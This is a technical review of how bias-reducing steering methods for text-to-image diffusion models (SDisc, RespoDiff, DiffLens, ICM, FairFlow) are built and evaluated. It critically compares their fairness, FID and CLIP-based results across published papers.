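Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, means of 3 and 5 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 give 4 + 1 = 5.

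FID rises when images become blurred, become less varied or show different subjects, and readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened. FID is also calculated without the prompts, so shuffling the images until every prompt had the wrong picture wouldn't change it.

MUSIQ, a network trained on people's ratings of image quality, scores one picture at a time and needs no reference set. It examines the picture at several sizes, so its score can reflect both fine detail and overall composition. Researchers usually average the scores, but the average doesn't measure variety, so a generator that produced the same excellent portrait every time would score very well.

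A third approach compares each steered image with the unsteered image from the same prompt and starting noise. Zaleska and colleagues use the cosine similarity of the two images' CLIP vectors, which they call CLIP-I. High values mean that steering changed little of the picture, but a method that does nothing scores a perfect 1. In their gender comparison, a fine-tuned model that barely changed the gender balance has the highest CLIP-I (0.92). So CLIP-I is useful for comparing methods that achieve similar balance.

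### Why results from different papers don't compare

The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion without steering. Zaleska and colleagues, whose steering method is called ICM, used version 1.5, and the others used version 1.4.

| Study | Reference set and number of images | FID | CLIP score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sreelatha and colleagues (RespoDiff) | COCO, 30,000 | 14.09 | 31.33, higher is better |
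| Schramowski and colleagues (*Safe Latent Diffusion*) | COCO, 30,000 | 14.43 | 0.75, lower is better |
| Zaleska and colleagues (ICM) | FFHQ face photographs, 2,000 | 120.06 | 0.6155, higher is better |

The two versions of Stable Diffusion are too similar to explain the gap between FIDs of 14 and 120. The ICM figure is higher partly because its reference set, FFHQ, consists of real portraits that differ from Stable Diffusion's in framing and style. The small sample also raises FID, because 2,000 images are too few to accurately estimate the covariance matrix's roughly 2.1 million distinct entries.

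The CLIP column mixes three scales. RespoDiff's 31.33 appears to be a cosine of about 0.31 multiplied by 100. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports a distance of 0.75, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25. The ICM paper gives the plain cosine as its formula, but its score of 0.6155 is much higher than CLIP normally produces for an image and its prompt. Rescaling the cosine from the range −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1 would explain the score, since a cosine of 0.231 would become 0.6155. If ICM's scores were rescaled this way, a loss of 0.001 on its scale equals 0.2 points on RespoDiff's.

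Comparisons within a single paper can have the same weakness. Sreelatha and colleagues took the base model's results from the paper that introduced SDisc, so their FID of 14.91 for gender debiasing and the base model's 14.09 may come from slightly different procedures. The first two rows of the table show that nominally identical setups can differ by 0.34.

### FID and the people in the reference set

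FID is lower when a generator matches the mix of people in the reference set. Suppose one feature were 1 for pictures of women and 0 for pictures of men. If women made up 40% of the reference set, a skewed generator with 10% women would add (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 to FID through the difference in means, while a balanced generator with 50% women would add only 0.01. If women made up 20% of the reference set, the two values would be reversed. Successful debiasing can therefore raise or lower FID without changing the quality of any individual picture.

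Debiasing raises FID in some published results and lowers it in others. RespoDiff's FID is 14.91 with gender debiasing and 12.82 with race debiasing, compared with 14.09 for the base model. With ICM, FID fell from the base model's 120.06 to 114.87 for age and 116.88 for race, but rose to 122.08 for gender. Demographic mix may not fully explain these changes, because steering can also alter backgrounds, framing and variety. Still, an FID below the base model's is poor evidence that debiasing improved the images. Researchers could reduce the effect of demographic mix by calculating FID separately for each group, using reference photographs of that group.

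### One model in several roles

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP to encode the prompt. The RespoDiff evaluation also uses CLIP to label each person's gender or race and to measure prompt alignment. Q16, which is used in safety tests, is also built on CLIP. An error in what CLIP has learned can therefore affect both the generator and several of its scores.

Bias in CLIP is especially likely to distort alignment scores for debiased images. Because CLIP associates men more closely with science and engineering, it may give a picture of a female engineer a lower score than an equally good picture of a male one. Replacing half the men with women would then lower the average score, and the drop would look like a loss of fidelity. A simple check is to compare CLIP's scores for pictures of male and female engineers that human raters consider equally good.

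In the ICM evaluation, FairFace supplies the demographic labels, but CLIP still measures both alignment and similarity to the original image.

### Criticism and replacements

*Rethinking FID* (2024), by Jayasumana and colleagues, reports that FID scores can conflict with human ratings, fail to reflect gradual improvements in an image and vary with sample size. Their replacement, CMMD, compares CLIP features instead of Inception features and doesn't assume that the features are normally distributed. But using CMMD in a debiasing study would give CLIP yet another role, and the score would still depend on the mix of people in the reference set.

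The main complaint about the CLIP score is that CLIP is not sensitive enough to how words relate. Lin and colleagues, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), note that it fails to distinguish a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse. Their VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. Sreelatha and colleagues also considered CLIP inadequate for complex prompts, such as "a group of friends on a picnic", and had GPT-4o rate alignment from 1 to 5.

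Human ratings avoid some of these problems but have others. Schramowski and colleagues showed people pairs of steered and unsteered images. At the strongest setting, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, yet raters judged the steered image equal or better in quality 64% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't by itself show a preference for steering. Schramowski and colleagues suspect that stronger steering added cheerful content, such as happy pets, which people liked for reasons unrelated to quality.

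### What a sound evaluation reports

- Results for the unsteered model from the same prompts, seeds, software and number of images.
- The version and threshold of every detector, the body parts that count as nudity, and whether the rate refers to images or prompts.
- The detectors' error rates on a hand-labelled sample that includes steered images.
- Results from at least one safety or demographic classifier that played no part in building the method.
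- The share of irrelevant or ruined images, so that they don't count as safe.
- Prompt alignment on the steered prompts, on unrelated captions and, for safety, on harmless prompts close to the boundary.
- FID with its reference set and sample size, plus a quality score for individual images, both broken down by demographic group.
- A blind comparison by human raters, with ties reported separately.

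## Learning a steering vector at the U-Net bottleneck

A steering vector that covers the whole bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 81,920 values. Researchers have to find values that change a doctor's perceived gender but not the white coat or the hospital corridor.

### Meaning at the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found that changes at the bottleneck predictably alter a picture's content. They edited faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, using a separate model for each, and none took a prompt.

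They first had to deal with a quirk of the sampler. Changing the network's noise prediction directly has almost no effect on the picture, because a deterministic sampler builds each step from two parts:

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

P_t = (z_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

D_t = √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε

P_t is the current estimate of the finished picture, and D_t adds back the noise that should remain at the next step. The prediction ε enters the two parts with opposite signs, so a change to it nearly cancels out. If ᾱ rises from 0.50 to 0.51 during a step, adding 1 to ε lowers the first part by 0.714 and raises the second by 0.700, a net change of only −0.014. Kwon and colleagues therefore used the altered prediction in P_t and the original one in D_t, so that the same change lowers the result by the full 0.714.

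This fix requires two passes through the U-Net at every step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a single pass with an adjusted steering strength gives very similar edits. This is plausible because ordinary denoising also relies on these small remainders adding up over many steps.

Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to produce the change needed for an attribute such as smiling. They trained it to make CLIP's vectors for the edited and original faces differ in the same direction as its vectors for the text "smiling face" and "face". Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

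A change to the bottleneck activations that made one face smile also made other faces smile. When the researchers instead optimised a change to the noise prediction on one face, it distorted other faces. Multiplying the bottleneck change by a larger number strengthened the smile, and multiplying it by a negative number reversed it. Changes for different attributes could be added together, and roughly the same change worked at every denoising step.

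These properties make a fixed steering vector worth trying. In one study, 80 participants preferred the edits to those of a fine-tuning method 95% of the time for ordinary facial attributes, but only 63% of the time for changes unlike anything in the training photographs, such as turning a person into a Neanderthal. The study does not show whether the same properties hold in a model that must also follow a prompt.

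A good vector is also hard to read directly from the activations, so most researchers train one instead. *SCALEX* (2025) describes bottleneck activations during ordinary generation as noisy and highly dependent on the denoising step, although trained directions can remain consistent across steps.

### Self-discovered directions

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, a different team from the one behind T2ISafety, introduced the method that later papers call SDisc. It learns a vector without human labels or a separate classifier:

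1. Generate 1,000 images with a prompt that names the concept, such as "a photo of a woman".
2. Freeze the network's weights and fill the vector c with random numbers.
3. Pick one of the images, add noise for a randomly chosen denoising step, and give the result to the network with the prompt "a photo of a person".
4. Add c to the bottleneck activations and let the network predict the noise.
5. Compare the prediction with the noise that went in, and adjust c to reduce the squared error.
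6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until c has had 10,000 updates.

In symbols, training minimises

L(c) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t⁺, y⁻, t; c)‖²

where z_t⁺ is the noisy picture of a woman, y⁻ is the prompt that leaves out her gender, and E is the average over images, steps and noise.

The prompt mentions only a person, but the noised image is of a woman. Because the weights are frozen, the error can fall only if c supplies what the prompt leaves out. If the 1,000 women also tend to be younger or closer to the camera than the model's usual "person", c can learn those differences too, because nothing restricts it to gender. Sreelatha and colleagues show SDisc images in which women look sad or elderly, but they chose these examples themselves while presenting a rival method.

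At generation time, the method picks a group at random for each image and adds that group's vector at every denoising step, with a strength of 1. It chooses with equal probability between a "woman" and a "man" vector to debias gender, and among three vectors to debias race. Li and colleagues did not use the asymmetric sampler.

The researchers trained the SDisc vectors only on "person" and tested them on the 36 WinoBias professions. The average gender deviation ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.17. They compared SDisc with UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which edits the model's weights and needs to treat each profession separately. UCE reached 0.22 on the standard prompts but 0.52 when the prompt included "successful", while SDisc rose only to 0.23. SDisc was probably less affected by the extra word because a vector at the bottleneck doesn't depend on which words the researchers thought of in advance.

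### RespoDiff

Sreelatha and colleagues argue that learning from finished pictures gives SDisc only indirect guidance. Their method, RespoDiff, learns from the network's own predictions. It trains two modules for each group. In the main version, each module is a vector that the network adds to its bottleneck activations. The first, r, is meant to produce the concept, and the second, u, is meant to keep the picture close to what the base model would have drawn.

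Each of the 5,000 training iterations starts from fresh noise. The steered model denoises it with the prompt "a person" down to a randomly chosen step t, which gives a partly denoised latent z_t. Training then updates the two vectors in turn.

The first update changes only r. The network receives z_t twice, once with the prompt "a person" and r in place, and once with the prompt "a woman" and no steering. The loss is the squared difference between the two predictions:

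L_resp = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, "a person", t; r) − ε_θ(z_t, "a woman", t)‖²

If this loss reached zero, adding r would have exactly the same effect as changing the word "person" to "woman".

The second update changes only u. It compares the fully steered prediction with the base model's prediction for the same neutral prompt, and its loss has a weight λ of 0.5:

L_sem = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, "a person", t; r + u) − ε_θ(z_t, "a person", t)‖²

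For any given r, this second loss falls to zero when u = −r, which cancels the steering completely. The balance between steering and fidelity must therefore depend on how fast u grows, which λ helps to set, and on when training stops. The loss also penalises the change of gender in the same way as an unwanted change of background, so u isn't guaranteed to remove mainly the side effects. The trained vectors do still steer, but we can't tell from the formula alone why they should stop at a useful point.

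After training, r and u add up to one vector. RespoDiff then picks a group at random for each image and adds that group's vector at every step, as SDisc does. The two methods differ only in the learned values of their vectors. Sreelatha and colleagues also trained vectors against nudity and violence in much the same way.

### How the two methods compare

The table gives the main results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Deviation ratios are computed over the WinoBias professions, and FID over 30,000 COCO captions with steering on. FDF is a fine-tuning method, and BAct guides the bottleneck activations towards set proportions.

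| Method | Gender: deviation ratio | Gender: FID | Race: deviation ratio | Race: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 14.09 | 0.56 | 14.09 |
| SDisc | 0.17 | 23.59 | 0.23 | 17.47 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.31 | 15.56 | 0.50 | 15.54 |
| FDF | 0.40 | 15.22 | 0.32 | 14.94 |
| BAct | 0.57 | 17.07 | 0.45 | 17.20 |
| RespoDiff | 0.14 | 14.91 | 0.16 | 12.82 |

Both vector methods remove most of the measured gender imbalance. RespoDiff's larger advantage over SDisc is in FID, where it stays within a point of the base model and SDisc is 9.5 points worse.

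That advantage depends on where the SDisc numbers come from. Sreelatha and colleagues copied the deviation ratios from the SDisc paper, but some of their other SDisc numbers don't match it. For prompt alignment on the gender-steered professions, they give SDisc a CLIP score of 26.61, whereas Li and colleagues report 27.33. RespoDiff scores 27.30, so the two methods are nearly equal on the original figure. Li and colleagues report FID only for their safety vectors (15.98), so the 23.59 for gender probably comes from a separate run, though the RespoDiff paper doesn't describe one.

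The results are averages over two random seeds, which is too few to show how much they vary between training runs. FDF's race score is not strictly comparable with the others, because FDF uses four racial groups and the others use three.

The averages hide large differences between professions. The table shows gender deviation ratios for seven of the hardest.

| Profession | Base model | SDisc | RespoDiff |
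|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Labourer | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Receptionist | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Hairdresser | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Housekeeper | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Nurse | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

SDisc has the lower score for 21 of the 36 professions, and RespoDiff for 14. RespoDiff's average is better because of five jobs: hairdresser, housekeeper, nurse, receptionist and secretary. Without them, SDisc averages 0.10 and RespoDiff 0.13.

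Sampling could explain that reversal. Nine of SDisc's 36 scores are exactly 0.00, but choosing each image's group by coin toss would produce only about three such scores with 100 images per profession. Li and colleagues therefore probably made a fixed 50 images with each vector, in which case the chance floor of 0.08 doesn't apply to SDisc. If RespoDiff's evaluation drew groups at random, chance alone would raise its scores by as much as 0.065.

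The base model's score of 1.00 for nurses means that CLIP labelled all of them as women. In Gupta and Brown's images from the very similar version 1.5, DeepFace labelled 35% of nurses as men. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of the classifiers was often wrong.

### Why some professions resist

When half the images get each vector, the deviation ratio has a simple interpretation. Let a_w be the share of images steered towards "woman" that show a woman, and a_m the share steered towards "man" that show a man. Women then make up ½a_w + ½(1 − a_m) of the batch, and the deviation ratio is

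Δ = |a_w − a_m|

For construction workers, Δ is 0.81. Even if the "man" vector worked every time, the "woman" vector could have worked in only about 19% of images. A weakness of Δ is that it would be 0 if both vectors worked 70% of the time, even though 30% of images would show the wrong group.

In Li and colleagues' tests, UCE brought the ratio for construction workers down to 0.06 with the same classifier, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 can evidently generate construction workers that CLIP recognises as women. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that a helmet and a work jacket lead CLIP to label women as men.

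The fixed strength is a more likely cause. Both methods learn how far to push the activations for an ordinary "person", then push them equally far for every profession. The prompt still acts on the U-Net's decoder through cross-attention after the network has added the vector, so a strong association between "construction worker" and men can outweigh the vector. An operator could raise the strength for such prompts, but would first have to identify them.

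Results for race are more even. No profession scores above 0.34 with RespoDiff. A perfectly fair generator would average about 0.07 with three groups and 150 images. But steering can also make an already balanced profession less balanced. The race deviation ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.31 for designers and from 0.20 to 0.31 for guards.

Sreelatha and colleagues repeated the experiment on SDXL, a larger model that also has a U-Net. The gender deviation ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.26 and the race ratio from 0.57 to 0.23, while FID rose by about one point in each case. The remaining gender imbalance is about twice that on version 1.4.

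They also tried Flux-mini, a small diffusion transformer. It has no bottleneck, so they applied the vectors to the text representations. The gender ratio fell from 0.71 to 0.27, but prompt alignment dropped from 24.73 to 23.65, a larger loss than on either U-Net model. This suggests that the training procedure can be useful elsewhere, but it provides little evidence about the bottleneck itself.

### Sparse autoencoders and DiffLens

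SDisc and RespoDiff treat the bottleneck as one block of numbers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a single number in the activations often helps represent several unrelated concepts. Changing it to adjust gender may also remove someone's glasses. Their method, DiffLens, rewrites the activations in terms of simpler features, then changes only a few of them.

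The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation h into a longer list of features f and keeps only the k largest. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

f = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec f + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, and b is a vector of constants. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared error of the reconstruction. For Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues used 5,120 features and set k to 32. Describing each activation with so few features encourages each feature to stand for something specific. They trained a single autoencoder for all denoising steps, using bottleneck activations from 100,000 generated face pictures.

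The next task is to find out which features affect gender. Shi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the bottleneck activations, the probability F that the image will show a woman. They then gave every feature a score:

S_i = (f_i − f_i⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(f⁰ + a(f − f⁰))/∂f_i da

Here f⁰ is a baseline set of feature values. The integral is the average sensitivity of F to feature i as all the features move from the baseline to their actual values. If a feature goes from 0 to 2 and F rises by an average of 0.1 per unit, the score is 0.2. Shi and colleagues summed the scores over 1,000 images and all denoising steps and kept the 30 features with the highest totals.

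During generation, DiffLens multiplies the chosen features by a number β and adds only the resulting difference to the activations:

h′ = h + W_dec(f′ − f)

With β = 1.5, a feature at 2 rises to 3, and the activation moves by one unit along that feature's column of W_dec. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in h unchanged. The columns act as steering vectors, but the effective strength depends on the image. Multiplication cannot introduce an absent feature, because a feature at 0 stays at 0 for any β. The method also allows adding a constant, which would avoid this, but Shi and colleagues used multiplication in their experiments.

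They tested the two components separately on P2, a face generator that takes no prompt. They measured fairness discrepancy for gender, which was 0.226 before steering.

| What the method changes | How it selects them | Fairness discrepancy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | Largest values | 0.190 | 34.27 |
| Autoencoder features | Largest values | 0.303 | 32.70 |
| Original activations | Attribution score | 0.072 | 41.68 |
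| Autoencoder features | Attribution score | 0.002 | 31.93 |

Selecting features by attribution accounts for most of the gain in balance, and the autoencoder mainly protects image quality. But a steering vector learned with Kwon and colleagues' method reached 0.003 on the same model, with a slightly better FID of 29.85. Each score comes from 10,000 images. A fair coin flipped 10,000 times would score about 0.006 on average, so 0.002 and 0.003 are equally good. For gender on a simple face generator, the autoencoder offered no clear advantage over a single vector.

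The results on Stable Diffusion were quite different:

| Method | Gender: fairness discrepancy | Age: fairness discrepancy | Race: fairness discrepancy | FID with gender steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.06 |
| Kwon-style vector | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166.11 |
| SDisc | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.37 |
| FDF | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.47 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.83 |

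The Kwon-style vector barely improved balance and made FID much worse, so success on a face generator doesn't guarantee success on a model that follows prompts. DiffLens did best on gender and age but was far behind SDisc on race. Shi and colleagues cite the complexity of racial categories and uneven data as reasons. Multiplying features may also contribute if the features for a rarely drawn group are usually at zero, because multiplication leaves them there.

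SDisc's gender result looks much worse in Shi and colleagues' tests than in Li and colleagues' original paper, but the two are compatible. For two groups, the deviation ratio is √2 times the fairness discrepancy, so Shi and colleagues' discrepancy of 0.305 corresponds to a deviation ratio of about 0.43. They tested doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. In Li and colleagues' results, the deviation ratio for doctors, nurses and receptionists averages 0.42. The difference comes from testing only four occupations, two of which SDisc handles badly.

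This choice also favours DiffLens because its autoencoder learned from images of named occupations, drawn from the same list as two of the test occupations, while SDisc learned only from "person". DiffLens's FID may be lower partly because steering changed the mix of people in the pictures.

DiffLens also needs a value of β for each group. Shi and colleagues list 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for old people, 5 for Black people, 1.5 for Asian and Indian people, and 1 for white, young and middle-aged people. A β of 1 changes nothing, so with these settings two out of three draws for age would leave the image unchanged. The base model is so unbalanced on age that changing the remaining third could reduce the discrepancy to about 0.36 at best, yet the reported value is 0.049. The listed settings probably belong to the face generator, so anyone reproducing the Stable Diffusion result would have to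 search for the right values.

DiffLens has the advantage that people can inspect what it changes. Shi and colleagues examined the effects of single features and found ones for short hair, moustaches and faces seen from the side. Side poses affected both perceived gender and age, because they often appear in pictures of older men. Steering towards "Black" often shortened people's hair. A classifier may respond to these cues, so a method can reach equal shares of each group by giving more people moustaches or short hair, while drawing each group in a more stereotyped way.

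## Choosing the layers and denoising steps to steer

SDisc, RespoDiff and DiffLens all change the bottleneck of a U-Net. Zaleska and colleagues object that researchers picked this spot by rule of thumb. SDXL has 70 self-attention layers to choose from, and diffusion transformers have no bottleneck. Steering every layer tends to damage the picture, so researchers need a way to find the few that matter. They also have to decide when to steer, because generation fixes some features of a picture, such as its layout, much earlier than others.

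### Ranking layers with linear probes

ICM, short for Implicit Choice-Modification, looks for layers whose activations reveal in advance which group the finished picture will show. Zaleska and colleagues describe this procedure for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. Generate images with prompts that leave the attribute open, such as "a photo of a person".
2. At every denoising step, record the activations of each attention layer and average them over all image positions. This gives one vector per image for each layer and step.
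3. Label the finished images with a classifier based on CLIP.
4. For each layer and step, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector. Such a simple classifier is known as a linear probe.
5. Rank the layers by the accuracy of their probes and keep the best two to four.

The probe models the log-odds that the picture will show a woman:

log( P(woman) / P(man) ) = w · h + b

The weights w point in the direction in which these odds rise fastest. ICM scales them to length 1 and uses the result as the steering vector:

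s = w / ‖w‖,  h′ = h + αs

Suppose w = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Then s = (0.6, 0.8), and a strength of 10 adds (6, 8) to the activations. This raises the log-odds by 5, which takes the probe's estimate from 50% to 99%. A strength of −10 lowers the log-odds by 5, towards "man", so the same vector can steer towards either group.

Averaging over positions shrinks the activations of one layer for 3,000 images from about 183 gigabytes to 0.2 gigabytes. Fitting all the probes took about 14 minutes on a 288-core machine. The researchers also tried a single vector derived from five denoising steps, which was ten times faster and worked about as well.

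For gender, the procedure selected one self-attention layer in the middle block and three in the first decoder block that contains attention. ICM therefore steers close to the bottleneck, although it chose these layers by measurement.

On the four-occupation benchmark that DiffLens used, ICM reduced fairness discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.087 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.133 for age and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race. DiffLens did better than ICM on gender and age, and SDisc did better on age and race. But ICM's weakest result, 0.266 for race, was better than DiffLens's 0.401 for race and SDisc's 0.305 for gender. ICM also had higher prompt alignment than any other steering method in the comparison.

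ICM draws a group at random once per batch of images rather than once per image, which increases the imbalance due to chance. If a batch held ten images, the 500 images for a prompt would involve only 50 draws, and even perfect steering would average a discrepancy of about 0.08. The gap between ICM's 0.087 and DiffLens's 0.046 on gender may therefore be unrelated to how well either method steers.

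### Self-attention or cross-attention

Zaleska and colleagues expected self-attention to matter most when a prompt leaves gender open. They reasoned that "a photo of a person" contains no word for gender, so cross-attention gets no information about it from the prompt, and the gender must come from the starting noise. That noise may slightly favor lipstick in one place and a particular hairstyle in another. Self-attention passes information between image positions until these features are consistent.

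Their probes were more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention. They then steered the same blocks after each type of layer and compared the fairness discrepancies. They also fine-tuned each type of layer on images generated from explicit prompts, such as "a face of a young doctor", but captioned with the open version of each prompt.

| Change to the model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
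| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |

Steering after self-attention was much more effective than steering after cross-attention for all three attributes. FID was nearly the same for gender (118.31 with self-attention and 118.39 with cross-attention), but for race it was higher with self-attention (129.51 against 120.28).

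Fine-tuning shows no such pattern. Self-attention layers did better for gender, and cross-attention layers did better for age and race. This comparison is uncertain because some of the labels may be wrong. The paper's main fine-tuning results exactly match the cross-attention row, but according to its appendix, fine-tuning for gender and age used the same layers as steering, which are all self-attention layers.

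The steering result also has explanations other than the one the researchers prefer. Within each block of the U-Net, self-attention comes before cross-attention, so a vector added after self-attention also changes how the image positions attend to the prompt, while one added after cross-attention comes too late to do this. Strength could also matter, because the published settings cover only self-attention layers, and a strength of 10 may be a large change for one layer and a small one for another. *EquiSteer*, for example, debiases by steering cross-attention with a strength that adapts to the case.

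The argument about missing words is weaker for occupations than for "a person". *LightFair* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning the text encoder, measured how much closer CLIP's vector for each of 80 occupations lies to images of one gender than to images of the other. Occupations with a larger difference had a stronger gender skew in the 500 images Stable Diffusion generated for each. So the vector for "CEO" carries information about gender, and cross-attention can pass it on.

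### Steering a few layers or all of them

Zaleska and colleagues tested layer selection on SDXL with the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They steered 100 images towards Obama and used CLIP-I to measure how similar each was to its unsteered version.

| Layers steered | Images showing Obama | Similarity to the unsteered image |
|---|---|---|
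| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The selected layers beat the random ones by 83% to 51%, a gap too large to be chance. The random layers' higher similarity is not an advantage, because they left more of the images unchanged.

The eight-point difference in success between steering 20 layers and steering all 70 could be chance with 100 images per row, so the main difference is in similarity. But at the same strength, steering all 70 adds three and a half times as many vectors. Steering all 70 layers more weakly might have preserved the images just as well. The experiment shows that selecting layers helps at a given strength, but not that fewer layers would still be better if the strength were tuned for each set.

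ICM also works on FLUX.1-dev, a multimodal diffusion transformer. Steering ten selected blocks towards "woman" raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering towards "man" raised the share of men from 39% to 95%. The images' similarity to the originals was 0.869 for "woman" and 0.831 for "man".

### Finding layers by causal tracing

An accurate probe shows that a layer's activations contain information about gender, but the layer may only be passing on what an earlier one decided. Causal tracing tests influence directly, by changing one layer and observing the picture. Chen and colleagues used it to choose layers for FairFlow, their method for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3:

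1. Using one seed, generate a source image for a prompt such as "male doctor" and a target image for "female doctor".
2. Run the source prompt again from the same seed, but at one layer replace the output for the image tokens with the output from the target run. Do this only while the noise level t is between 1.0 (pure noise) and 0.7.
3. Measure how close the new picture is to the target.
4. Repeat for every layer, and average the scores over occupations and over pairs that differ in gender or race.

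The score for layer l is

C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(x_patched, x_target)

where x_patched is the picture with the swapped layer and LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look. A high score means that swapping this one layer brings the picture close to the target.

In FLUX.1-dev, the scores peak sharply at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54, counting from 0. Stable Diffusion 3 has a less distinct pattern, and the researchers kept its six highest-scoring layers: 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call these layers "semantic binding hubs".

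They then examined the attention patterns to work out what each hub does. Attention in the earliest hubs spreads over the whole image, which suggests they set its overall structure. In layer 18 of FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 of Stable Diffusion 3, image tokens attend most strongly to the attribute word in the prompt. In the last hubs, attention between image tokens becomes global again, apparently spreading the attribute across the picture. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev doesn't fit this account well, because it shows little attention activity of any kind. The researchers suggest the layers after it process the attribute without attention.

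One weakness of this procedure is that LPIPS compares whole images, so a layer that controls pose or background could score highly without affecting gender. Chen and colleagues assume that changing only the attribute word leaves the rest of the picture fairly stable. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found otherwise when they generated same-seed pairs of men and women in 20 occupations. In all four models they tested, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the man was more often at work and the woman more often idle or posing. FairFlow's prompts ask for "a photo of a face", which limits such differences but doesn't remove them. Scoring each swap with a gender classifier as well as LPIPS would separate changes in gender from other changes in the image.

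### Training and applying FairFlow's vectors

FairFlow learns one steering vector per hub layer for each attribute. Chen and colleagues run the network three times on the same noisy latent: with the source prompt, with the target prompt, and with the source prompt plus the vectors. Training minimises

L = λ_hub · (1/|H|) Σ_l ‖ĥ_l − h_l^target‖² + λ_out · ‖ô − o^target‖² + λ_reg · (1/|H|) Σ_l ‖c_l‖²

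Here H is the set of hub layers, c_l is the vector for layer l, and ĥ_l and ô are the steered activations and prediction. The superscript "target" marks values from the target run. The weights are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.01.

The first term makes the steered activations match those for "female doctor" at each hub. The second does the same for the network's final prediction, much like the first of RespoDiff's two losses. The third keeps the vectors short, which limits how much they can encode incidental differences such as lighting.

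During generation, FairFlow adds the vectors to the image tokens while t is between 1.0 and 0.7, then restores each activation's original length:

h̃_l = (‖h_l‖ / ‖h_l + αc_l‖) · (h_l + αc_l)

Rescaling a steered activation to its original length limits the total change, but it also weakens the original content. For example, adding a steering vector of length 7 at a right angle to an activation of length 10 gives a sum of length 12.2. Rescaling that sum to length 10 reduces the original component from 10 to 8.2 and the steering component from 7 to 5.7.

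FairFlow doesn't steer the text tokens, yet it reverses their drift towards the stereotype. Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a feedback loop in which an emerging male face strengthens the text's male associations, which then reinforce the face. If they are right, correcting the image tokens early also stops the text tokens from adding to the bias later.

The table gives F, the fairness score on which 1 means equal shares.

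| Attribute | FLUX.1-dev: base | FLUX.1-dev: FairFlow | Stable Diffusion 3: base | Stable Diffusion 3: FairFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.084 | 0.600 | 0.113 | 0.597 |
| Race | 0.164 | 0.489 | 0.176 | 0.656 |
| Gender and race jointly | 0.135 | 0.556 | 0.156 | 0.494 |
| Average | 0.128 | 0.548 | 0.148 | 0.582 |

On FLUX.1-dev, no competing method averaged more than 0.344. Fair Diffusion came closer on Stable Diffusion 3, averaging 0.523 with a better gender score than FairFlow (0.648), but its average MUSIQ image-quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.488. FairFlow's fell only to 0.715. The absolute scores are rough because each test occupation had only six images, but the gains over the base models are too large to be due to sampling error.

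Applying the trained vectors takes only a few additions and rescalings, hence the overhead of just 0.056 seconds per image mentioned earlier.

### How much the choice of layers contributes

Chen and colleagues also tested variants of FairFlow on Stable Diffusion 3. These are their F scores:

| Variant | Gender | Race | Gender and race jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
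| Raw difference at the hubs | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.134 |
| Trained vectors, "bottom" layers | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.310 |
| Trained vectors, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Trained vectors, hub layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

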